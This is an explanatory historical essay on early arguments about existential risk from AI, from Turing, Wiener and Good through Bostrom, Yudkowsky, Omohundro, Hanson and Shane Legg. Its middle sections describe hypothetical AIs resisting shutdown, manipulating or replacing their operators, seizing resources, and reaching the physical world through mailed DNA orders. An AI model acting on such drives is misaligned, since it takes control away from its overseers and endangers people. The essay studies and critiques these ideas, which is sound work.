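# What the founders of AI labs said about existential risk before 2015

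## Who were the founders, and what warnings did they inherit?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that machines more capable than people could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Before 2015 only a small circle argued about it at any length, and several of its members founded, funded or bought laboratories set up to build such machines. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, a London laboratory. Larry Page ran Google, which bought DeepMind in 2014. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, went on to co-found OpenAI. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on AI and its dangers, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer from the team behind Skype, gave money to that kind of work. They disagreed about how much harm a machine could do and about confinement, which means keeping a capable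 AI safe, whatever its goals, by limiting its contact with the outside world. They also disagreed about whether a refuge, a separate settlement on Earth or off it, could outlast a disaster that killed everyone elsewhere.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. A superintelligence greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. A machine could be an AGI without being a superintelligence, and much of the argument depended on how quickly AGI would lead to superintelligence.

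The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its usual meaning. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they threaten and how badly. An existential risk threatens everyone and leaves no chance of recovery. He defined it as one where the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", so extinction is only one case. Bostrom called sudden extinctions "bangs", and gave other names to futures in which people survive but never get far, or in which civilization slowly loses everything worth having.

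Bostrom also defined risk subjectively, based on what people know at the time. Some of the people who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have, but nobody knew that for certain before the test, so the test was an existential risk by his definition. By the same reasoning, someone can take dangerous AI seriously without believing it likely.

In 2002 Bostrom ranked the possible bangs very roughly by probability, as a basis for discussion. He put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. His example was a machine that is given a math problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device to solve it, killing the person who asked.

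### The inherited warnings

The idea that machines might displace people is older than the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline Luke Muehlhauser compiled while running the Singularity Institute, begins with the novelist Samuel Butler. In 1863, Butler predicted that machines would come to hold "the real supremacy over the world" and called for all of them to be destroyed.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, took up Butler's idea in a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible and considered the consequences. He reasoned that the machines would not die, could improve their thinking by talking to one another, and would soon surpass "our feeble powers". He concluded: "At some stage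 therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control."

Turing gave little support for that strong claim. He described no mechanism beyond learning and conversation, and spoke of control, not extinction. The discussion also included an off switch from the start. In a milder remark from the same year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Turing supposed that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but added that even so the species would feel "greatly humbled".

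Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, explained why the switch might not be enough. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) began with existing programs. Some played checkers, learned from the record of past games, and could beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of practice. Wiener thought this refuted the comforting idea that nothing comes out of a machine except what its maker put in.

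Wiener's main point was that a machine can work too fast for its operator to control. To prevent a disaster, the operator has to see what the machine is doing, understand it, and act in time. If the machine works far faster than the operator, the operator finds out too late that it should have been switched off, even if the switch works perfectly. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which patients with sound muscles cannot stand because they get no information about where their limbs are. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner could go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

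People now remember the article for Wiener's warning that if we use a machine we cannot interfere with once it has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His grimmest example was nuclear war. A machine could not be trained on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would leave no survivors. It would have to learn from war games, and if their scoring differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might pursue a winning score even if that destroyed the country.

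Wiener's warning does not depend on superintelligence. He thought that for a long time there would be some level at which the brain beat the machine, and the bottle factory is not intelligent at all. He did expect the problem to grow, though, because people want their machines to be both intelligent and obedient, and complete intelligence and complete obedience "do not go together".

Irving John Good supplied what Wiener left out, a reason to expect machines far beyond us. Good was a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early. The argument that made the paper famous is short:

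1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

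The first two steps are hard to dispute, but the conclusion depends mostly on the third and fourth, which are less certain than Good's "unquestionably" suggests. If a machine is better than every human engineer, it can build something better than they could. It does not follow that it can build something better than itself, or that each improvement will be as easy as the last. People have argued ever since about how fast such a process would run.

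The argument also assumes that the first ultraintelligent machine already exists. Good had a separate reason for thinking one would come. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make people in the usual way. Good replied that anyone who could build a merely human-level machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about twice the money. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* reproduces the passage. Good thought it more likely than not that this would happen in the twentieth century, but it did not. His guess that the machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" has proved much more accurate, since today's leading systems run on artificial neural networks.

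James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who wrote a book about AI risk, complained that people who quote the passage often leave out the proviso in the fifth step. For example, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends the sentence at the last invention "that man need ever make". Leaving out the proviso makes a conditional promise look unconditional. The proviso itself has a problem, because Good expected the machine to explain how to control it, and that explanation is useful only if the machine is already trustworthy.

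In a 1959 paper quoted in Muehlhauser's timeline, Good wrote that the intelligence explosion might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1970 Good had also stopped trusting the off switch as a safeguard. Good argued that a machine with the aim of staying on could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. It could also have its critics ridiculed and, if necessary, locked up. Good therefore thought people should watch the machine's motivation, as they do with politicians. Good proposed an association to consider the matter and hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980.

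The founders also inherited two later warnings. In 1966 a writer named Cade, whom Muehlhauser also quotes, warned of an arms race. Cade argued that any nation guided by a superior machine would dominate the rest, so somebody would eventually build one, and other nations would have to submit or hand over control to machines of their own. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge credited Good with understanding the runaway process but not "its most disturbing consequences." Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

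The later circle knew whose ideas these were. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues began *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* with Good's 1965 proposal and described the Singularity Institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Bostrom's example of the solar-system calculator is much like Wiener's example of the bottle factory, but with Good's ultraintelligent machine in control.

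### The people and their organisations

Good's association came thirty years late, and it first aimed to build the machine. Yudkowsky, aged twenty, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's official purpose until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals stay good for humanity however capable it becomes. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to believe that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and the institute began to focus on that danger. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. MIRI (2013) said it changed its name because Singularity University had just acquired its annual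 conference, the Singularity Summit, and the two organisations' names were too easy to confuse.

Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the goal of building AGI. Google bought it in January 2014. The American news site Observer reported the price as £400 million.

Musk, the investor Sam Altman and a group of researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015, so its founders spoke as individuals when they discussed extinction before then. Musk, who said the most about it, was running the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX.

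| Person | Position before 2015 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Co-founder of DeepMind | Chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind |
| Demis Hassabis | Co-founder and head of DeepMind | Chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet |
| Elon Musk | Head of SpaceX and Tesla | Co-founder of OpenAI; left its board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023 |
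| Larry Page | Co-founder and chief executive of Google | Chief executive of Alphabet until 2019 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-founder of the Singularity Institute | Co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) |
| Jaan Tallinn | Programmer on Skype; donor to research on AI risk | Early investor in the AI company Anthropic |

The year 2015 is a natural place to stop because an open letter that January brought existential risk to the attention of the wider AI profession, and the founding of OpenAI that December turned some of the people who had been discussing the risk into competitors. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had already reached the best-seller lists in 2014, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015).

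### Two kinds of evidence

The evidence for what these people thought before 2015 consists of papers, blog posts, talks and interviews from the time, and recollections that they or their acquaintances published years later in biographies, interviews and court filings. Many of the famous anecdotes are recollections, including Musk's quarrel with Page over whether machines should be allowed to replace people, and the conversation in which Hassabis told Musk that Mars would be no escape from AI.

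Recollections have some value as evidence, but the people offering them have interests at stake. Musk already owned xAI when he sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024. His account of why OpenAI was founded may be accurate, but it is also one side's account in a lawsuit against a business rival. Suleyman now runs AI at Microsoft, which competes with Google. All of them also know what happened later, which makes it tempting to remember having been worried or calm when events would justify it.

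Even records made at the time go out of date quickly. Yudkowsky published a plan for bringing about superintelligence on 1 January 2000 and declared large parts of it obsolete that September, so a quotation from "Yudkowsky in 2000" needs a month attached. The records are also incomplete. Many of the ideas first came up on the extropians mailing list, an email forum for enthusiasts of future technology that opened in 1991, and Muehlhauser reported that its early discussions were private by agreement among the subscribers. He put the cut-off at 1998, but when a reader pointed out that the public archive contained posts from 1996 and 1997, he replied that the year was probably wrong. Later compilations also contain errors. Timelines Wiki dates the Singularity Institute's name change to 2012, but the institute's own announcement is dated 30 January 2013.

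When Barrat went to Virginia to ask about Good, who had died at ninety-two, Good's former assistant Leslie Pendleton remembered that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. Pendleton looked through Good's papers and found a biographical note that he had written in 1998 for an award ceremony, but that nobody had read out. In it, Good wrote in the third person that he suspected the word "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should now be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

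## How could a computer program endanger all of humanity?

Good's argument is a reason to expect machines far more capable than people, but not a reason to expect them to hurt anyone. The people who worried before 2015 thought a program could be dangerous even if nobody designed it to hate us. They argued that almost any goal would give a capable machine reasons to take resources and avoid shutdown, that its makers would probably get the goal slightly wrong, and that it might improve too fast for anyone to correct the mistake.

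They did not assume the machine would be conscious, either. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) pointed to the leading chess programs, which pursue a goal very well without being conscious.

### Why almost any goal could be dangerous

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, also used chess in the best-known version of the argument about goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless the designers explicitly counteract them. He presented the paper at a conference on AGI in Memphis on 3 March 2008. A speaker on the ethics of military robots had just suggested that some of the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines. According to the published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro replied that a carelessly designed chess robot would be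 dangerous too, and would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

Omohundro treats an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. A robot whose goal is to win chess games can't win any after it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. To use made-up numbers, suppose the robot would win ten games a day for another year if left alone. Letting someone unplug it would lead to no more wins, while an attempt to resist with a one in a hundred chance of working would lead to 36.5 wins on average. The robot also has a reason to acquire more computers, energy and matter, because they would let it play more or better chess, and its goal gives no weight to the harm to whoever had them before.

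Omohundro derived further drives in the same way. Better software would help the robot in every future game, so it has a reason to improve itself. A change that altered its goal would be a disaster by the standards of its present goal, so it also has a reason to keep that goal intact. Omohundro expected such a machine to end up with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The machine would then choose the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

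EU(*a*) = Σ p(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*)

Here p is the probability of an outcome *o*, U is its utility, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Omohundro expected this because of a theorem from economics, which he took to show that an agent whose choices do not fit the formula can lose resources for nothing. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never get anywhere better. Business competition and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting, while a machine that examined its own design could look for all of its weaknesses.

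Omohundro allowed a few odd exceptions. For instance, a machine might add revenge to its goals and let its rivals see this, to deter them from attacking. He thought it hopeless to forbid self-improvement, because a machine that could not change its own code might build another machine to run the improved version.

The argument works best for a machine that makes plans in the physical world and has a goal it can never finish. It is weaker as a claim about almost any goal. Chess programs have been better than every human player for many years, but none has resisted being switched off, because they choose only among chess moves, and protecting the power supply is not one. The theorem does not support the broader claim, because it concerns agents that already have preferences about the world, and a system may be very good at its job without having any.

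Yudkowsky had made a large part of Omohundro's point seven years earlier, with more qualifications. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the term "convergent subgoals" for aims, such as becoming more effective, that serve many different final goals. A machine with these subgoals will usually also aim to survive. He added that a machine would not develop such a subgoal if it contradicted the final goal, and that a machine with a goal it can achieve permanently has no reason to keep existing after achieving it.

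Others rejected the whole idea. The AI researcher Mark Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethical behaviour. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled that people at some of his lectures stood up, red in the face, and screamed, but that his nine-year-old nephew followed the logic easily.

### The machine that had to prove a theorem

A machine that only has to prove one theorem could still be dangerous before it finishes. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the 2010 edition of their standard AI textbook, credited an example of this to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* reproduces the passage. In the example, somebody asks a program to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The program takes over all the resources of Earth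 to build more powerful supercomputers to help it find the answer.

The example is hard to date. Yudkowsky described it in 2001 as the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", and said that people often asked him about failures of that kind. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, recalled Minsky making a similar remark around 1990, while chairing Drexler's doctoral committee, that a machine trying to play perfect chess might convert the resources of the universe into computers. Drexler was writing twenty-five years later, but his account fits Minsky's earlier work. Minsky (1984), in an epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, warned that if we leave the choice of means to a servant, we may find out too late that it misread our goals. He thought the greatest risk would come from programs that make themselves more powerful, because "the slightest accident of careless design" could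 lead them to put their goals ahead of ours. Even so, Minsky found the catastrophes hard to take seriously, because he expected people to test AI thoroughly before using it.

In 2001 Yudkowsky was not very worried by the example of an AI that turns the solar system into a computer to work on a proof. He reasoned that a Friendly AI would be solving the problem because a person had asked it to, so killing that person would defeat the purpose, and an AI clever enough to convert the solar system would be clever enough to notice this. As a simple safeguard, he suggested having the AI check how many grams of matter a plan would affect, and think much harder about plans that would affect a lot. He thought only "sheer gibbering stupidity" would lead somebody to make the proof the AI's sole final goal. He also expected plenty of harmless mistakes of this type in the laboratory first, which would warn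 people.

AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that came out of work with the company's model, Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The blog post *Are Mathematicians in Jeopardy* (2011) had playfully predicted that an IBM machine called Thomas J. would claim a proof on 22 February 2026, about nine months before the actual release.

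Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis without using up Earth's resources, but this does not test Minsky's example. Minsky's machine had the proof as its overriding goal, could seize computers, and needed far more of them than it had. Alpöge, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), said that he guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. Anthropic's existing computing power was evidently enough. A fair test would need a system that could seize more resources and would gain by doing so, and nobody should want to run that test. The proof does show that a machine can be good enough at mathematics to settle a famous problem without behaving like the machine in the example. Any danger must therefore come from what the machine is trying to do and what it can reach, not from mathematical skill alone.

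### Training a machine on smiles

The dispute over smiles began with a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. He suggested that people first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness would serve as a reward and unhappiness as a punishment. Hibbard called this emotion unconditional love for all humans.

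In June 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter on AI and global risk that used the proposal as an example of technical failure, meaning a design that does not do what its designer thinks it does. He asked whether a superintelligence with such values would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. To show how training can go wrong, he also told a story about a US Army neural network. Its makers thought it had learned to spot camouflaged tanks, but it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The writer Gwern Branwen later looked into the story's origin and concluded that it was probably an urban legend, so it is better treated as an illustration than as evidence.

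Hibbard objected by email on 5 June that he had never proposed using the army's kind of network (Hibbard, 2006). He said that any machine worth calling superintelligent would recognise human expressions better than people do, and would "certainly not be fooled" by tiny smiley faces. He had also changed his proposal in a 2004 paper. In the new version, one set of learning processes would keep relearning what humans and their happiness are, with people's agreement as its reward, while another would learn how to act to make them happy.

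Yudkowsky (2006) replied the next day that more intelligence would not help. The machine cannot reject its code as a set of silly instructions, because the machine is the code. Also, early in its development the machine cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody ever marks one as a mistake. By the time it can make them, a vast number of tiny smiles would outweigh any number of frowning programmers. Yudkowsky admitted that for some years he had judged how stupid an outcome was by how far it was from what he wanted. This was a large part of why he felt reassured in 2001, when he expected a sufficiently clever machine to notice its mistake.

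Hibbard (2006) replied on 7 June, asking Yudkowsky to clarify whether he thought reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, must fail to produce intelligence or must fail to produce friendliness. Hibbard withdrew the idea of hard-wired recognition but kept human happiness as the goal.

Yudkowsky's best reply came on 12 June, when Yudkowsky (2006) separated two abilities that are easy to confuse. Any machine can tell a smiley face from a human smile, since the two pictures contain different pixels. Whether it will put them in different categories is another matter. He imagined a machine trained on three human smiles, marked as good, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked as bad. Two rules fit these examples perfectly:

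- Count only smiling humans as good.
- Count anything shaped like a smile as good.

Later the machine sees pictures of eighteen new things, including two human smiles and three smiley faces. The rule about humans picks out two good items, and the rule about shapes picks out five. The new pictures don't show which rule the trainers meant. A more powerful machine would have the same problem, because the examples never contained that information.

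Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's newer design had the same flaw. If people's agreement is the reward, the machine might fill the galaxy with tiny speakers playing "Yes! Good job!"

Hibbard (2006) gave a good answer to part of this on 15 June. People rely on one another to classify things in the same way, and they nearly always agree about what a human is. A sufficiently intelligent learner rewarded for agreeing with people would learn those categories too. It is inconsistent to suppose that a machine can rule the galaxy but cannot learn what everyone means by "human", and inconsistent assumptions can prove anything. In his published response, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to truth.

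Hibbard was right that machines could learn to recognize what people mean by a smile. Today's language models have learned this from human writing, and they can easily explain why a molecular smiley face is not a happy person. But his answer assumes that the machine's reward really is agreement with people. Yudkowsky objected that engineers do not know how to give a machine exactly that reward, rather than something that only matched it during training. A machine could understand what its trainers meant and still pursue something else. The 2006 exchange did not settle how likely that is.

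Hibbard did not think AI was safe either. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he had argued that companies would build machines to value profit and governments would build them to value power, so regulation was needed to protect the public. He thought the Singularity Institute trusted researchers' good intentions too much.

### From a network connection to the physical world

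Yudkowsky published the finished chapter in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. It also describes how a program without a body could act in the physical world. In his example, a superintelligence with an internet connection works out how to predict how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, then pays or tricks somebody into mixing the products, which assemble into a primitive molecular factory that can build better ones. After that, it would no longer need people to do physical work for it. It could kill people without hating them, because their atoms would be useful for something else.

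DeepMind's program AlphaFold has since done much of the first step. By 2020 it could predict the structures of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. The rest is much more speculative, since predicting the shape of a natural protein is far easier than designing a working factory out of new ones. Yudkowsky also gave no evidence that thinking alone could replace years of experiments. He offered this scenario as one possible route, because he thought a superintelligence would probably find a faster one. That is reasonable to say about a much cleverer opponent, but it makes the claim hard to test.

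### How quickly could a machine improve itself?

A machine with a bad goal would be more frightening if people did not have years to notice the problem. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. The process dies out if each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, but keeps growing if it leads to 1.0006. A researcher would see almost no difference between the two, so years of slow progress would not prove that progress must stay slow.

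Bostrom turned the question of speed into a formula in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply the effort, but Bostrom was interested in what happens once the machine supplies most of it.

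A simple example shows how much depends on recalcitrance. Suppose the machine does the work of improving itself, so the effort is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. The machine starts at *I* = 1 and at first improves at a rate of 0.1 a year.

| Recalcitrance | Rate of improvement | *I* after *t* years | Time to double | *I* at year 2 | *I* at year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in step with *I* | 0.1 | 1 + 0.1*t* | 10 years | 1.20 | 1.9 |
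| Stays constant | 0.1 × *I* | e^(0.1*t*) | 6.9 years | 1.22 | 2.5 |
| Falls as 1/*I* | 0.1 × *I*² | 1 / (1 − 0.1*t*) | 5 years | 1.25 | 10 |

If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence (*I*), the machine's extra ability only just offsets the extra difficulty of improving it, and progress is linear. If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes five years, the second takes two and a half, and *I* becomes infinite at year 10. A real machine would run short of chips, electricity or time for experiments long before then, and the formula would no longer describe it, but by that point the machine might already be far more intelligent than humans.

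After two years the three machines are almost impossible to tell apart, as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. The formula also can't be used to determine which row is right, because there is no agreed scale for *I* and people disagree about how recalcitrance is likely to change. Legg, for one, had doubts about fast self-improvement.

### One machine or a whole economy?

The fullest argument about this took place in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Both men expected AI to change the world enormously, and Hanson thought the world economy might one day double every few weeks or months. Yudkowsky thought a single system could advance far faster than everyone else, while Hanson expected growth to spread through the economy, with many machines and firms improving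 together. If Yudkowsky was right, one system with a badly chosen goal could decide everyone's future. On Hanson's view, such a system would face many others of similar power.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which asks investors for money to develop a set of tools that improve one another and plans to keep them secret until it can "take over the world". He asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance. He then gave the real case of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and gathered a skilled team to do it. In 1968 the team showed the public the first computer mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext. Engelbart had the right idea decades early, in the most powerful technology of the century, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up.

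Hanson's best argument is his explanation for this. He doubted that even visiting the future to see modern tools would have helped Engelbart much. Useful tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. A small team cannot produce them all alone, and others copy the good ones it does produce. Hanson thought this was why farming and industry had spread much more widely than the earliest form of life, which seems to have wiped out every competitor. Information had come to leak more easily, and he expected that trend to continue.

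Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools helped human engineers but never improved their brains, which mattered most. An AI that improved its own ability to design AI would become better at making further improvements. He called this "recursivity", and thought it explained why human brains took over the world while Engelbart did not. Humans had not needed to trade with chimpanzees for small insights, and chimpanzees could not copy what humans did. An AI built very differently from its rivals might be just as hard for them to copy. It might also take over poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs.

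Hanson did not see why AIs would have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools. History supports his argument better, since he could point to many inventions that spread and Yudkowsky could point to very few takeovers. But history includes no machine that could do its own research, the only case Yudkowsky was discussing. Yudkowsky also objected when Hanson seemed to treat dominance as unfriendliness, arguing that a machine more powerful than all its rivals could still be Friendly if it did not kill people or order them about.

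The first evidence from machines doing some of this work came in 2025 and 2026. In March 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the length of software task that a model could complete half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. The length was about an hour, and had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) put the doubling time at 3.6 months and the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. In Bostrom's terms, machines now supply a good deal of the effort. Yudkowsky would have predicted this faster doubling, but it does not show that self-improvement was the cause, because companies were also spending far more money.

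Coming up with new ideas has been harder for AI models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

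A lack of computing power may also hold back a machine that has plenty of good ideas. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent gains in capability, which fits Yudkowsky's argument. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A machine cannot get more chips overnight just by thinking, and buying them makes its owner depend on the rest of the economy, as Hanson would expect.

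So far no laboratory has left the others behind. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first, second and third in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. Information has leaked between competitors much as Hanson predicted, although the race is between a few very rich companies and looks less like a whole economy than he imagined. A close race also fits Yudkowsky's scenario, in which one system pulls away only once it becomes good enough at research, and the models Epoch AI tested had not reached that level.

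## What did Shane Legg say about the danger before and after co-founding DeepMind?

Before 2015, Shane Legg made more checkable statements about AI risk than any other lab founder. He expected human-level AI around 2028 and thought AI was the greatest danger of the century. He also doubted that anyone could make an AGI safe before working out how to build one, and he did not expect the first AGI to improve rapidly without human help.

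Legg is a New Zealander who trained in mathematics and then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, according to Lecture List (2009). In 2003 he started a PhD in Lugano, Switzerland, under Marcus Hutter, who had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect general-purpose agent. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it because it needs infinite computing power, but theorists can study its exact definition.

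Legg's early arguments with Yudkowsky were about this model. On a mailing list for AGI researchers, Yudkowsky said he knew of a fair test that people could pass but a cut-down version of AIXI could not. Legg guessed that the test involved statements like Kurt Gödel's, which are true but unprovable within a given system of mathematics. Yudkowsky said it did not, and that the machine would probably beat people at spotting such statements.

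Legg's doubts about Friendly AI also drew on Gödel. Around 2006 he thought he had the outline of a proof that nobody could prove a powerful AI to be friendly, but the outline did not hold up. His thesis contains a related result that does hold up. According to *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), USI's notice of his thesis defence, an extremely powerful prediction algorithm cannot be simple. Complex algorithms that powerful do exist, but nobody can prove that any particular algorithm is one of them.

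This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to derive a superintelligence on paper, but it does not rule out a proof of safety. A mathematician could assume that a design is powerful and prove only that it would then be safe. Engineers might also accept good evidence of safety instead of a proof, as they do with bridges.

### A formula for intelligence

The best-known part of the thesis is a definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had collected experts' informal definitions of intelligence, picked out what they had in common, and turned it into mathematics. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, put the result in words as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula is:

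Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, such as a game of chess, which determines what the agent observes and what rewards it gets. The sum runs over every environment that has computable probabilities and rewards adding up to at most 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
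- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment. Each extra bit halves it, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.
- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg applied this measure to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Suppose that describing chess takes 500 bits and describing the task of predicting an endless row of zeros takes 10 (both lengths are made up). Perfect chess would then add at most 2^(−500) to Deep Blue's score, which is a decimal point followed by 150 zeros and a 3. A trivial program that can only predict the zeros would get about 0.001. Legg admitted that this ranking was counter-intuitive, but he wanted to measure generality, and Deep Blue could only play chess.

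The definition matters for the argument about danger because it separates an agent's ability from its goals. An agent scores highly if it earns whatever reward an environment offers, whether or not the goal is good. Yudkowsky and Omohundro made the same separation when they argued that a very capable machine could pursue something terrible or pointless. The formula doesn't show that such a machine is likely, because it doesn't specify what goals real designers would give it.

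The formula also cannot serve as a practical test, because no program can compute K in general and its value depends on the programming language used to write the descriptions. In 2023 Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that the choice of language was still unresolved. By then he preferred to use human intelligence as the reference point.

### The last chapter of the thesis

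Legg wrote the closing chapter for readers who thought the subject belonged in science fiction. He claimed only that nobody could rule out superintelligence, not that it was coming. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 25 watts, while a large supercomputer in 2008 used 10 megawatts, or 400,000 times as much. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 75 metres a second, and the wires on a microchip carry them 4 million times faster. He thought it would be odd if the brain were the most intelligent machine possible, when machines already fly higher and move faster than any animal.

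Legg described several ways to build a machine intelligence, including scaling AIXI down, simulating the brain's cortex, and evolving an intelligence inside a computer. With 10^14 synapses and neurons firing up to about 100 times a second, the cortex might perform roughly 10^16 operations a second. He added that if this estimate was 100 times too low, people would have to wait ten years for a fast enough computer, which would have meant 2018. In 2022, Frontier in Tennessee became the first publicly ranked machine to reach that speed, 10^18 operations a second, on the standard test.

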